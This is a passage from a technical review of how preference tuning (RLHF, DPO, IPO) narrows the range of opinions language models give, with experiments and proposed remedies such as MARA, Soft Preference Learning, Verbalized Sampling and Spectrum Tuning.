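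They found evidence that this happens in practice in Llama 2 7B and an older model, OPT 1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and computed the first answer's share of the pair's combined probability. This share was usually close to 0 or 1 in the reference models, while the reward models' preferences were much less extreme. With such a lopsided reference model, even a β of 1 leaves one answer with almost no probability.

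This evidence is weaker for opinions than for individual texts. As Xiao and colleagues suggest, length may explain the extreme shares, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Two essays in favor of the same policy can differ in probability by a factor of billions. Adding up the probabilities of all the essays on each side could give a far more even split between the views.

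GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the objective as a whole. They find that under common settings, a perfectly optimized model would concentrate on a single kind of answer. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before fine-tuning. This collapse is the correct solution to the stated problem, so better optimization would bring a model closer to it.

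*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. This direction, the reverse KL, has a reputation for fitting one peak of a distribution and neglecting the others. The proposed remedy approximates the opposite direction, the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that the reputation comes from simple models, such as a single bell curve that has to cover two peaks. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks by minimizing either divergence, but the target usually has only one peak.

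Switching the penalty to the forward KL changes the target, but the target still exaggerates the majority. In the 60/40 case with an even reference model, Xiao and colleagues' formula for this penalty gives the majority's answer a probability of 89% when β is 0.1 and 98.8% when β is 0.01. They also prove that a broader family of divergences leaves the reference model's bias in place. The direction of the KL may still affect how training proceeds, since a model that learns from its own samples can't reinforce answers it never produces.

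### How real training departs from the optimum

Developers rarely train until a model reaches the optimum, π*. Stopping early leaves it somewhere between the reference model and π*. If training has covered half the distance, measured in log-odds, the model matches the optimum for twice the β. In the 60/40 case with a β of 0.1, the majority's answer would have a probability of 88% instead of 98.3%. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to use early stopping, and they accept that it reduces the bias, but it can't remove a bias built into the target.

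DPO has the same optimum in theory, provided the data contain the real vote shares. With only one judgment per pair, or only the majority's verdict, every pair looks unanimous, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the value of β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes how DPO can then overfit the preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separate reward model normally acts as a restraint, and DPO doesn't have one. This could be why DPO moved models' stances much further than PPO did when Bhatia and colleagues trained on pairs with opposing views.

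An alternative called IPO limits this effect by replacing the reward in the formula with an answer's average win rate, which can't exceed 1. If each answer in the 60/40 case is compared equally often with the other answer and with itself, the win rates are 55% and 45%. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model then gives the majority's answer 73% of the time. But if the developer records only which answer the majority preferred, the win rates become 75% and 25%, and the model gives that answer 99.3% of the time.

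*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that when there are more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers each one is compared with. *Preference as Reward* adds that IPO controls only the gap between the two answers in a pair. The probabilities of both answers can drift far from those in the reference model, and so can the probability of a third view that appears in no pair.

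Other departures make a model narrower than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal model would drop the invalid answers and keep the full variety of valid ones, but a real network may be unable to do this exactly. Suppose it can either keep its range and be valid 97% of the time, or settle on one answer that had a 10% probability under the reference model and be valid 99% of the time. The second option adds about 2.3 to the KL divergence. On the same scale, the gain in validity is 0.02/β, which is 2 at a β of 0.01 and 4 at 0.005, so lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 makes the single answer score higher overall.

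The training updates can also favor whichever answer is already more likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes idealized training that maximizes the average reward. The push an answer receives is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two answers with probabilities of 40% and 30% each earn a reward of 1, and a third answer, with the remaining 30%, earns 0. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.3, but their pushes are 0.12 and 0.09, so the more likely one increases its lead even though it is no better. If all the answers were equally good, every advantage would be zero and the lead would not grow, but a model nearly always gives some probability to worse answers.

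An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account better than it fits their own formula. They rewarded Qwen2.5 3B equally for writing "1" or "2", and in all but one of the ordinary training runs the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely before training. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so training went beyond it unless that ratio was already extreme.

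Measurements on assistants often show less narrowing than the formula predicts. In Olmo 3, DPO removed far less of the variety on PRISM than supervised fine-tuning had. One likely reason is that most preference pairs contain two answers with the same stance, so training may create little difference in score between opposing views.

### A controlled test on cultural values

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested amplification directly by rewarding a model for taking one side of a disagreement and varying only the strength of the training. It used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural value. One question, for instance, contrasts a carefully scheduled holiday with a flexible one, a choice that reflects attitudes to uncertainty. For each of the six values, the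 researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, making twelve runs per setting. They tested the models on 1,536 questions left out of training, including every question about work and family.

Their main measure is the share of questions on which the model, given a neutral prompt, assigns a higher probability to the trained side's answer. Because the runs come in pairs trained on opposite sides, the average starts at 50%. Supervised fine-tuning on one-sided answers raised it to nearly 100% early in the first pass through the data in GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

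The change carried over to written answers, though the models were trained only on multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, Llama's answers moved from 4.00 to 5.54 after 48 updates and 6.09 by the end of training. In a smaller experiment on Pew's political questions, the researchers trained Llama on the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Llama then took the trained side on 93% of new questions.

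With RLHF on Llama, the result depended on the KL penalty, β. When every training label favored the same side, that side led on 52% of questions at a β of 0.2, 57% at 0.1, 69% at 0.05, and between 86 and 96% at 0.02 and below. The researchers calculated the objective exactly over the two options instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise can't explain the pattern.

The runs with a strong penalty also show inherited bias. At a β of 0.1, models stayed on the side Llama initially favored on four of the six values, whichever side the researchers rewarded. Training toward deference to authority overcame this bias only once β fell to 0.02, and training toward competitive achievement only at 0.005. The typical reward gap was 0.42 for deference and 0.08 for achievement, which is consistent with the formula's prediction that a smaller gap needs a weaker penalty to overcome the same initial bias.

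The researchers then added disagreement by flipping the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. With the weakest penalty, a β of 0.001, the majority side led on 92% of questions with no labels flipped, 93% with a quarter flipped, and 70% with 45% flipped. At a β of 0.2, all three figures were between 47% and 58%.

The reward models explain most of this. With a quarter of the labels flipped, they still scored the majority side's answer higher on 83 to 100% of new questions, depending on the value. With 45% flipped, their accuracy was often close to chance, and the typical gap between the two answers' scores was 0.01 or less. A correctly fitted gap for a 55/45 vote would be 0.20, but these reward models had received only six or seven updates. At a β of 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by about 22,000.

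Each question in this test had one label, and flipping labels made the "wrong" side win on a minority of questions. The reward model learned which side usually won and applied that rule everywhere. The test is relevant to developers who collect one judgment per prompt, because their reward models get much the same data, but it does not reproduce a 60/40 split among raters on a single question.

The main measure also records only which answer is ahead. A model that gave the trained side 51% on every question would score 100%, so these results confirm that training makes one side dominate across questions without confirming the near-certainty that the formula predicts for each. Many RLHF models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the researchers trained each configuration only once, which may explain the dip to 86% at a β of 0.002. The written answers are a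 useful check, and they moved the same way, from 4.42 at a β of 0.2 to 6.16 at 0.001. (The training also made models worse at taking the opposite side when told to.)

With DPO, the trained side led on nearly every question at every penalty, including a β of 2. This fits the argument that DPO's penalty does little to restrain the model when the labels are unanimous. However, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini for DPO and Llama for RLHF, so the difference between the DPO and RLHF results could come partly from the models.

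### Changing the objective to test the cause

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing it should reduce the narrowing, even with the same raters and preference data. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy at a weight of exactly 1. At the optimum, the probability of each answer y is proportional to exp(r(y)) and the reference model has no influence, so a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the model's answers.

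Removing the reference model also makes the text less fluent, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model has never learned to score them. After preference matching, OPT 1.3B's perplexity (lower usually means more natural text) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. One of Llama 2 7B's responses degenerated into repeating the word "thank" hundreds of times. The researchers therefore restricted preference matching to text that the reference model finds sufficiently probable and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

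The measure of success was the divergence between the tuned model's preferences over pairs of answers and the reward model's. For Llama 2 7B at a β of 1, the restricted method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57, so the objective accounts for part of the mismatch. But perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, whereas a remedy for narrowing should raise entropy. The answers also more than doubled in length, which makes the entropy figures hard to compare, but there was no clear gain in variety.

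GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards instead, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It treats every answer above a chosen score as good, and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. Each good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

The bonus for unfamiliar answers exactly cancels the reference model's bias, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both nearly equally often. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause the collapse seen in ordinary runs.

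Training Qwen3 1.7B on real chat requests gave mixed results. Ordinary training reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 3.88, while the two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured with embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under ordinary training and was no better under MARA, at 0.186 and 0.193.

MARA's target is also wrong if the aim is to match a given public's opinions. If both answers to a question passed the threshold, MARA would split them 50/50, whether the public was split 60/40 or 90/10. Because it gives each acceptable answer the same probability, a view with twice as many acceptable wordings would appear twice as often.

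Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its current probability. This removes the advantage of already being more probable and makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Bradley–Terry scores are unsuitable for this method because only the gaps between them are meaningful. Scores of 0.41 and 0 describe the same votes as scores of 1.41 and 1, but the first pair would give a 100/0 split and the second would give 58/42.

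Slocum and colleagues provide the most direct test of the penalty itself. The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other, the cross-entropy, charges the model for text that the reference model finds unlikely. In ordinary RLHF both have the weight β, so a developer who weakens the pull of the reference model also weakens the reward for variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight, α, and the optimum becomes

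π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β recovers ordinary RLHF. The next table shows what each objective would do with the 60/40 vote.

| Objective, with β = 0.1 where it applies | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 98.3% | 96% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% |
| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 88% | 83% |
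| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 60% | 58% |

Slocum and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model after supervised fine-tuning and trained several versions on the same preference data, changing only α, the weight on entropy. The version equivalent to DPO was considerably more overconfident on multiple-choice tests than the starting model. Raising α reduced the overconfidence until the models were better calibrated than the starting model, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the excess confidence comes from the weight on entropy and not from the preference data alone. But the tests have right answers, so the result doesn't establish that raising α restores minority opinions in the right proportions.

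A second experiment compared written answers to 500 prompts, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. For one diversity measure, GPT-4o mini judged how much the answers disagreed, which comes closest to counting viewpoints. At a given level of quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more diversity than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of these measures. Quality still fell as α increased, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1, where the formula continues to favor the majority.

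Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the votes may explain why full proportionality worked less well. In the preference data for the written-answer experiment, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. If 40% of raters choose a wrong answer by mistake, a model that gives the right answer 98.3% of the time is better than one that reproduces their mistakes. Ordinary DPO performed best on easier mathematics problems. But if the 40% hold a different view about immigration, the same amplification almost entirely removes a real opinion.

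The votes look identical in both cases, so a developer has to decide which disagreements to preserve before choosing α. Dierking and colleagues propose an objective that makes this choice explicit by setting a target mix of views only for selected prompts.

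## What a tuned model still knows about other views

When RLHF has made a view extremely rare in a model's answers, the model may have lost the view or may only have stopped giving it. Suppose a tuned model always argues that the city should close its center to cars. Asking it what share of residents oppose the closure tests whether it can describe the division of opinion. Showing it two answers and asking which one an opponent would give tests whether it can recognize the opposing view. Telling it to argue as an opponent tests whether it can adopt that view on request. Repeating the original question tests whether it ever volunteers a case against the closure. Tuned models are usually good at describing the division of opinion but bad at volunteering other views. How well they recognize and adopt those views depends a good deal on their training.

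### Describing a public and simulating its members

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They write many short profiles, or personas, have the model answer as each one, and pool the answers. Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions with five-point answer scales. Their 100 personas specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations drawn from a Pew sample. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once for the percentage of the public that would choose each option, the distance was 0.22.

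Pooling does badly because GPT-4o hardly varies its answer for a given persona. In a test that repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, 57 of them produced the same answer every time. A real person might be that consistent, but a persona with six attributes stands for a large group of people who disagree. If 60% of the group would agree with a statement and the model answers "agree" every time, the pooled answers show 100% agreement. More realistic personas didn't help, as profiles copied from the people who had answered each question still gave a distance of 0.48.

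Even on the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to Pew's results than the pooled answers were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49), so the advantage of describing isn't limited to questions where GPT-4o describes public opinion accurately. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also had smaller distances when describing (0.24 to 0.29) than when pooling (0.44 to 0.53).

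In the data of Meister and colleagues, a uniform guess had an average distance of about 0.36. The questions were different, but the comparison suggests that a model with a distance of 0.22 knows something about public opinion. It may partly be recalling published polls. Jang and colleagues warn that descriptions may be less accurate for populations outside the training data, where nobody can check them in advance.

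*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also separates simulating individual respondents from estimating a whole distribution, and finds that base and tuned models have different strengths. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described people's responses more accurately than they simulated them, while models trained on behavioral data tended to do the reverse. Language models are therefore not inherently poor at simulation.

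The percentages a model states can differ from its own answer probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two rank different answers first for the same group and question. Stated percentages can also be stable without being accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to state how likely a given traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports. With repeated requests, a model's leading choices soon stabilized. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 from changing details in the prompt. The study covered travel choices, but repeating a question to one model can't confirm its estimates of public opinion either.

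### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the other answers

Raising the sampling temperature makes improbable answers more likely, and Jang and colleagues calculated how high it would have to go to recover answers that tuning has made improbable. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, then read the probabilities of the two letters. Their log probabilities differed by 14.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without the instruction the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture had made the model more certain of A.

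At temperature T, a gap of g nats gives odds of e^(g/T). A 70/30 split requires g/T to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so T must be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, where A is still about 1,600 times as likely as B.

A higher limit wouldn't solve the problem, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each lie 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 17, A and B together would appear about once in 12,000 draws, and nearly all the other draws would be nonsense. Different questions would also need different temperatures. For a target of 50/30/20, the gap between the top two options was 3.75 nats, which requires a temperature of about 7.

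These gaps come from artificial targets and may be smaller on opinion questions. On 13 of the Pew questions, though, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance between the model's answers and the public's only from 0.479 to 0.463.

Instructions didn't help much either. Jang and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o about its bias, showing it sample answers in the right proportions, and having it reason step by step. In one prompt, they told it to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it to an answer using the target percentages. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. In 200 attempts, its numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

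### Asking for several answers at once

GPT-4o did far better when asked for many answers in a single request. When Jang and colleagues asked for lists of 20 answers in stated proportions, its lists came within 0.05 of the target on all five tasks. Five other models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did equally well. The order of the 20 answers barely changed from one list to the next, so GPT-4o was describing the distribution in list form rather than making 20 random draws from it.

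Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a method called Verbalized Sampling, which applies this idea to ordinary requests. Users prompt the model to sample five possible responses from the full distribution and give a numerical probability for each. In a variant, they request only unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. An application can show the user all five responses or choose one at random.

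The explanation builds on typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text. A collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. When a user requests a joke about coffee, that reply is one particular joke, but when the user requests five jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied set.

The researchers tested this on poems by Tulu 3 70B, whose developers released its intermediate versions. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% after both stages. A different prompt could therefore still recover much of the variety that DPO removed from ordinary answers, though the score remained about a third lower than the base model's.

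Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers, and little from asking for their probabilities. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. The probabilities appeared to matter more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order.

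*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it gave 89.8% of the valid ones after a plain request and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that difference came from where the instruction appeared. The original prompt puts it in the system message, which sets a model's general behavior, and a plain request placed there produced 68.1% of the valid answers.

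Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran a test closer to human attitudes, since diverse jokes don't establish that a model will produce diverse opinions. A model played a person whom another model was trying to persuade to give money to a children's charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the amounts donated closer to those of real participants in the same situation. On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found that it did about as well as their own method of asking for percentages, with a distance of 0.23 compared with 0.22. Both methods therefore give a fairly accurate account of public opinion.

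### Changing the wording between requests

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona rather than one description of the whole public. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile in the prompt from one persona to the next. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 questions, either reordering the options or rephrasing the question alone produced more than half of the gain. Random changes in spacing, punctuation and opening words had very little effect.

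Random noise would also bring a collapsed set of answers closer to a divided public, so a smaller distance doesn't prove that the method recovers real opinions. But the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also became more like the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, and noise wouldn't cause that. In Qwen3 8B, the pooled answers moved toward the percentages that the same model gave when asked to describe the public, and ended closer to those than to a uniform spread. The changes in wording therefore seem to draw out some of the model's information about public opinion. The remaining distance of 0.36 is large, about the same as that of the uniform guess in Meister and colleagues' data.

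Rephrasing also draws more varied answers from open-ended questions, where there are no options to reorder. Jang and colleagues asked four tuned models questions such as what the country's most important problem is. Using ten paraphrases instead of one wording raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, with the largest increases in the models that had repeated themselves most. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, varied the language in which a model reasons before answering, which led to broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

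### Adapting to examples

A user may want one particular perspective instead of a range of them. Steerability is a model's ability to take up that perspective when prompted, and there is better evidence that tuning causes a real loss of this ability.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues distinguish steerability from the more familiar use of examples to prompt an ability the model already has, as when a few sample translations prompt it to translate. Steerability requires the model to adjust its predictions to information it could not already have. For example, it might have to predict a person's next survey answer from that person's earlier ones.

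The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks of this kind. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised accuracy in seven. Two of the improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference fine-tuning teaches. The researchers tried three prompt formats on the tuned models and used the best result, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the losses.

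The researchers also ran the same procedure on eight tests of ordinary abilities. Out of 24 comparisons, tuning raised accuracy in eight, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in two. The tuned models could evidently still use examples to perform a familiar task, but they had more trouble when the examples called for answers to which they would otherwise have assigned a low probability.

Overconfidence like Gemma's and Qwen's on the World Values Survey can't explain the 35 declines in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first.

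Sorensen, Newman and colleagues leave the cause to later work, but suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to overcome, or that developers may train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. In nearly half of the comparisons, accuracy did not change significantly, so the ability has weakened but not disappeared.

### Losing and regaining the opposing view

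Dierking and colleagues produced a much more severe loss by deliberately training models toward one side of a cultural value. In their steering test, they described a value, such as personal autonomy, and told the model to choose the answer that fit it, even if it would usually recommend the other one. In the recognition test, they only asked which of two answers expressed that value. A model passed a question only if it answered correctly for both sides of the value, so a model that always chose the trained side would score zero on both tests.

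The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on questions left out of training. The last row gives a judge model's ratings of written answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means balanced and 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side leads with a neutral prompt | 50% | 100% | 90% |
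| Recognizes the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Chooses the requested answer for each side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Takes the requested side in writing | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After one-sided training, the model nearly always chose the trained side, whichever view the instruction requested. Dierking and colleagues ask whether the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, or could tell but did not choose it. On most questions where the model failed the steering test, it also failed the recognition test, which suggests that it couldn't tell. But a model that has learned to pick the same side in every two-option question would fail both tests even if it could still tell the answers apart.

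The written answers support this less drastic interpretation. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, the model scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 before training, but its answers still leaned toward the requested side. The model could still argue for a view even though it almost never chose the answer expressing that view from a pair.

The researchers then trained the collapsed model only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt either side. Both recognition and steerability rose above 90% after a small number of updates. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the earlier training had erased the opposing view. The recovery doesn't prove that the model lost steerability because it lost recognition. The prompts for the two tests are worded alike, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have carried over some of what it learned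 from one to the other.

Recognition training also had side effects. Afterward, the judge could rate only 87% of the written answers, and only 21% in the worst of the twelve runs. The trained side's share of questions fell to 74% and 35% in two runs, but stayed at 92% or more in the other ten.

Results were less dramatic in the smaller experiment on Pew's political questions, which compared very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans. One-sided training lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% but raised its recognition of each group's answers from 13% to 33%. A model can therefore get better at recognizing a group's answer while getting worse at giving that answer on request. Recognition training then raised steerability to 64% and recognition to 66%, but the side the model had been trained on still led on 90% of the questions.

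A model can also remain steerable even when it gives one side nearly every time by default. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, recognition and steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% at a β of 0.05. These models learned only from examples that favored one side, while ordinary assistants' training combines many aims. The experiments show what strong pressure toward one view can do, but they don't estimate how much ordinary assistants have already lost.

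### What happens when a user asks an ordinary question

Tuned models can describe other views well and still adopt them poorly because the tasks differ. A question about how many residents oppose closing the center has a correct answer, and tuning generally rewards correct answers, but answering as an opponent may require a response that tuning has made improbable. Recognition questions also have correct answers, so we might expect recognition to survive tuning. In Dierking and colleagues' main experiment, it may have suffered because the test used the same choice between two answers as the training did.

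A model's knowledge of other views does little for someone who only asks whether the city should close its center. A model that can state that 40% of residents oppose the closure may still argue only for it. A user who asks for the percentage learns how common the opposing view is but not the reasons for it, and the figure depends on which group they ask about.

A developer could apply Verbalized Sampling to every request without the user having to know about it. If the application shows all five answers, the user may see several positions but has more to read. If it picks one at random, each user still sees only one position. The five answers could also all argue for the same side. The tests with poems and jokes don't rule this out, because they measured how different the texts were, not how many positions they took.

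Users already word their questions differently, so tests that repeat one prompt may exaggerate how alike the answers are across a real audience, although a person who asks once sees only one answer. Even with 200 wordings for each topic, though, Wright and colleagues found less variety in the models' answers than in search results.

Better steerability helps people who know which view they want. Someone who has never heard of closing the center only at weekends can't ask for arguments in favor of it, and an assistant may never bring it up even if it could argue for it well. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, recognition training restored the model's ability to take either side, but with a neutral prompt the trained side still led on nine questions out of ten.

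## Retraining a model toward a chosen range of views

Better prompts and recognition training can get a tuned model to give other views on request, but they leave its default answers largely unchanged. To get the model to give those views without being asked, a developer has to train it toward a stated target. The target may be a distribution, such as the 32/31/27/10 split among Greeks on abortion, or a list of views that each answer should cover. Several such methods work in small models, and one restored most of the spread that ordinary tuning had removed.

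### Spectrum Tuning: many answers from one source

Cross-entropy loss favors a model that gives answers in the same proportions as its training data, so one way to widen a model's range of views is to train it with that loss again on suitable data. Sorensen and colleagues do this in Spectrum Tuning, using more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Most of the tasks have no single right answer. The sources include individuals' survey answers, votes from online town halls, haiku, baby names and tosses of a biased coin.

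Each training text contains many answers from one source, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a task and its description, such as "one person's answers to a survey about city transport".
2. Shuffle that source's questions and answers. Some tasks, such as the haiku, have only answers.
3. Join the description and the shuffled pairs into one text. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description.
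4. Train the model to predict the text, but count the loss only on the answers. Without a description, the first answer doesn't count either, because the model has nothing to predict it from.

The model sees the data once, which limits memorization.

Suppose 60% of the people in the data favor closing the city center to cars. If that question comes first, the model's input shows only that someone is answering a survey. Predicting 60/40 gives the lowest average loss, so the model learns to match the population. If the question comes later, the model can use the person's earlier answers, so it learns to adapt to the individual. For example, if 90% of those who support higher parking charges also favor the closure, the model should predict 90/10 for someone who has just supported higher charges.

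Shuffling matters most for lists. When asked for a random country in Asia, a tuned model often names the same one every time, and a base model is more likely to name countries that come up often in its training text. A shuffled list of all the countries does not push the model toward any one of them.

Sorensen and colleagues checked this account by changing which answers counted toward the loss. When only the first answer counted, the models matched target distributions as well as before, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.067 compared with 0.069. But they made less use of examples. After seeing three, they produced 33 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, down from 42. When only the last answer counted, the divergence rose to 0.103.

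### What Spectrum Tuning restores and what it costs

The main experiments started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used test data from sources not used in training. In 21 comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning brought the answers closer to the target distribution in 10, made no significant difference in 10 and did worse in one. The average divergence from the target was 0.083 for the base models, 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.228 for the developers' own tuned versions.

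The gains over the base models were small for opinions. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen. On political statements judged by UK residents, no model changed by more than 0.004. The largest improvements came on random draws from an urn. GlobalOpinionQA was somewhat similar to the training data, which included OpinionQA, since both datasets rely heavily on Pew's questions.

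The clearer benefit of Spectrum Tuning is that it makes models more likely to give a valid answer. The base models put about half their probability on valid options, while the Spectrum-Tuned models put more than 90% there. The Spectrum-Tuned models also keep a spread of answers close to the base model's and have a tuned model's ability to follow a description.

Sorensen and colleagues also applied the same training to models that their developers had already tuned into assistants, and fewer than 39,000 training texts undid most of the measured narrowing. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for the versions built on base models. Given only a description of the task, the assistants had produced 11.7 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. After retraining they produced 33.4, compared with 36.7 for the versions built on base models. The result doesn't settle whether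 the training uncovered a range that the assistants still had or taught them a new one, because both would produce the same scores.

The retrained models are poor chatbots. The table compares the Spectrum-Tuned versions, built from base models, with the developers' assistants on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

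| Model | AlpacaEval 2: assistant | AlpacaEval 2: Spectrum-Tuned | IFEval: assistant | IFEval: Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.8 | 5.9 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.1 | 30.4 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 3.6 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

These scores are close to the base models' scores, so Spectrum Tuning did little damage to the base models' abilities, but it doesn't teach a model to be an assistant. The scores also don't show how much ability an assistant would keep if a developer retrained it this way. In a test with human judges, Spectrum-Tuned Gemma gave more distinct usable replies than the assistant did, but it often ignored requirements such as "in five words". The models also try to follow any description, so a developer would have to add the ability to refuse harmful requests.

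### Survey answers as training data

Spectrum Tuning uses a broad mixture of data, but a developer who cares about one survey can train on that survey alone. That is how Skobelev and colleagues brought four assistants of 2 to 4 billion parameters close to the rate at which two people's answers match. If p(y) is the share of answer y, the chance of a match is

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

For the Greek answers on abortion, C is about 0.28. A model that divides its answers 97/1/1/1 has a C of 0.94, so two of its answers match 3.3 times as often as two Greeks' answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which the researchers call over-dispersion. A model that gave each option 25% would be only slightly too varied for Greece, with a ratio of 0.89. It would be far too varied for Indonesia, where 93% give the same answer and the ratio would be about 0.29.

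Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to make a model's opinions too narrow or too broad. With little data, though, chance alone makes a model too narrow on average. Suppose the public splits 60/40, so that C is 0.52, and two training runs on small samples produce models that split 70/30 and 50/50. The splits average 60/40, but the models' average C is 0.54. A model that starts out nearly uniform can instead be too broad, because it has not yet learned which answers are popular. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in C can't exceed the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. As training brings q closer to p, the model's spread must therefore approach the human spread.

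In their experiments, after about 3,000 training examples, each of them one person's answer to one question, the typical ratio of the model's match rate to the human rate stayed within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human rate. Qwen3.5 2B started near that rate, but early in training its answers to the US General Social Survey matched 2.2 times as often as people's did.

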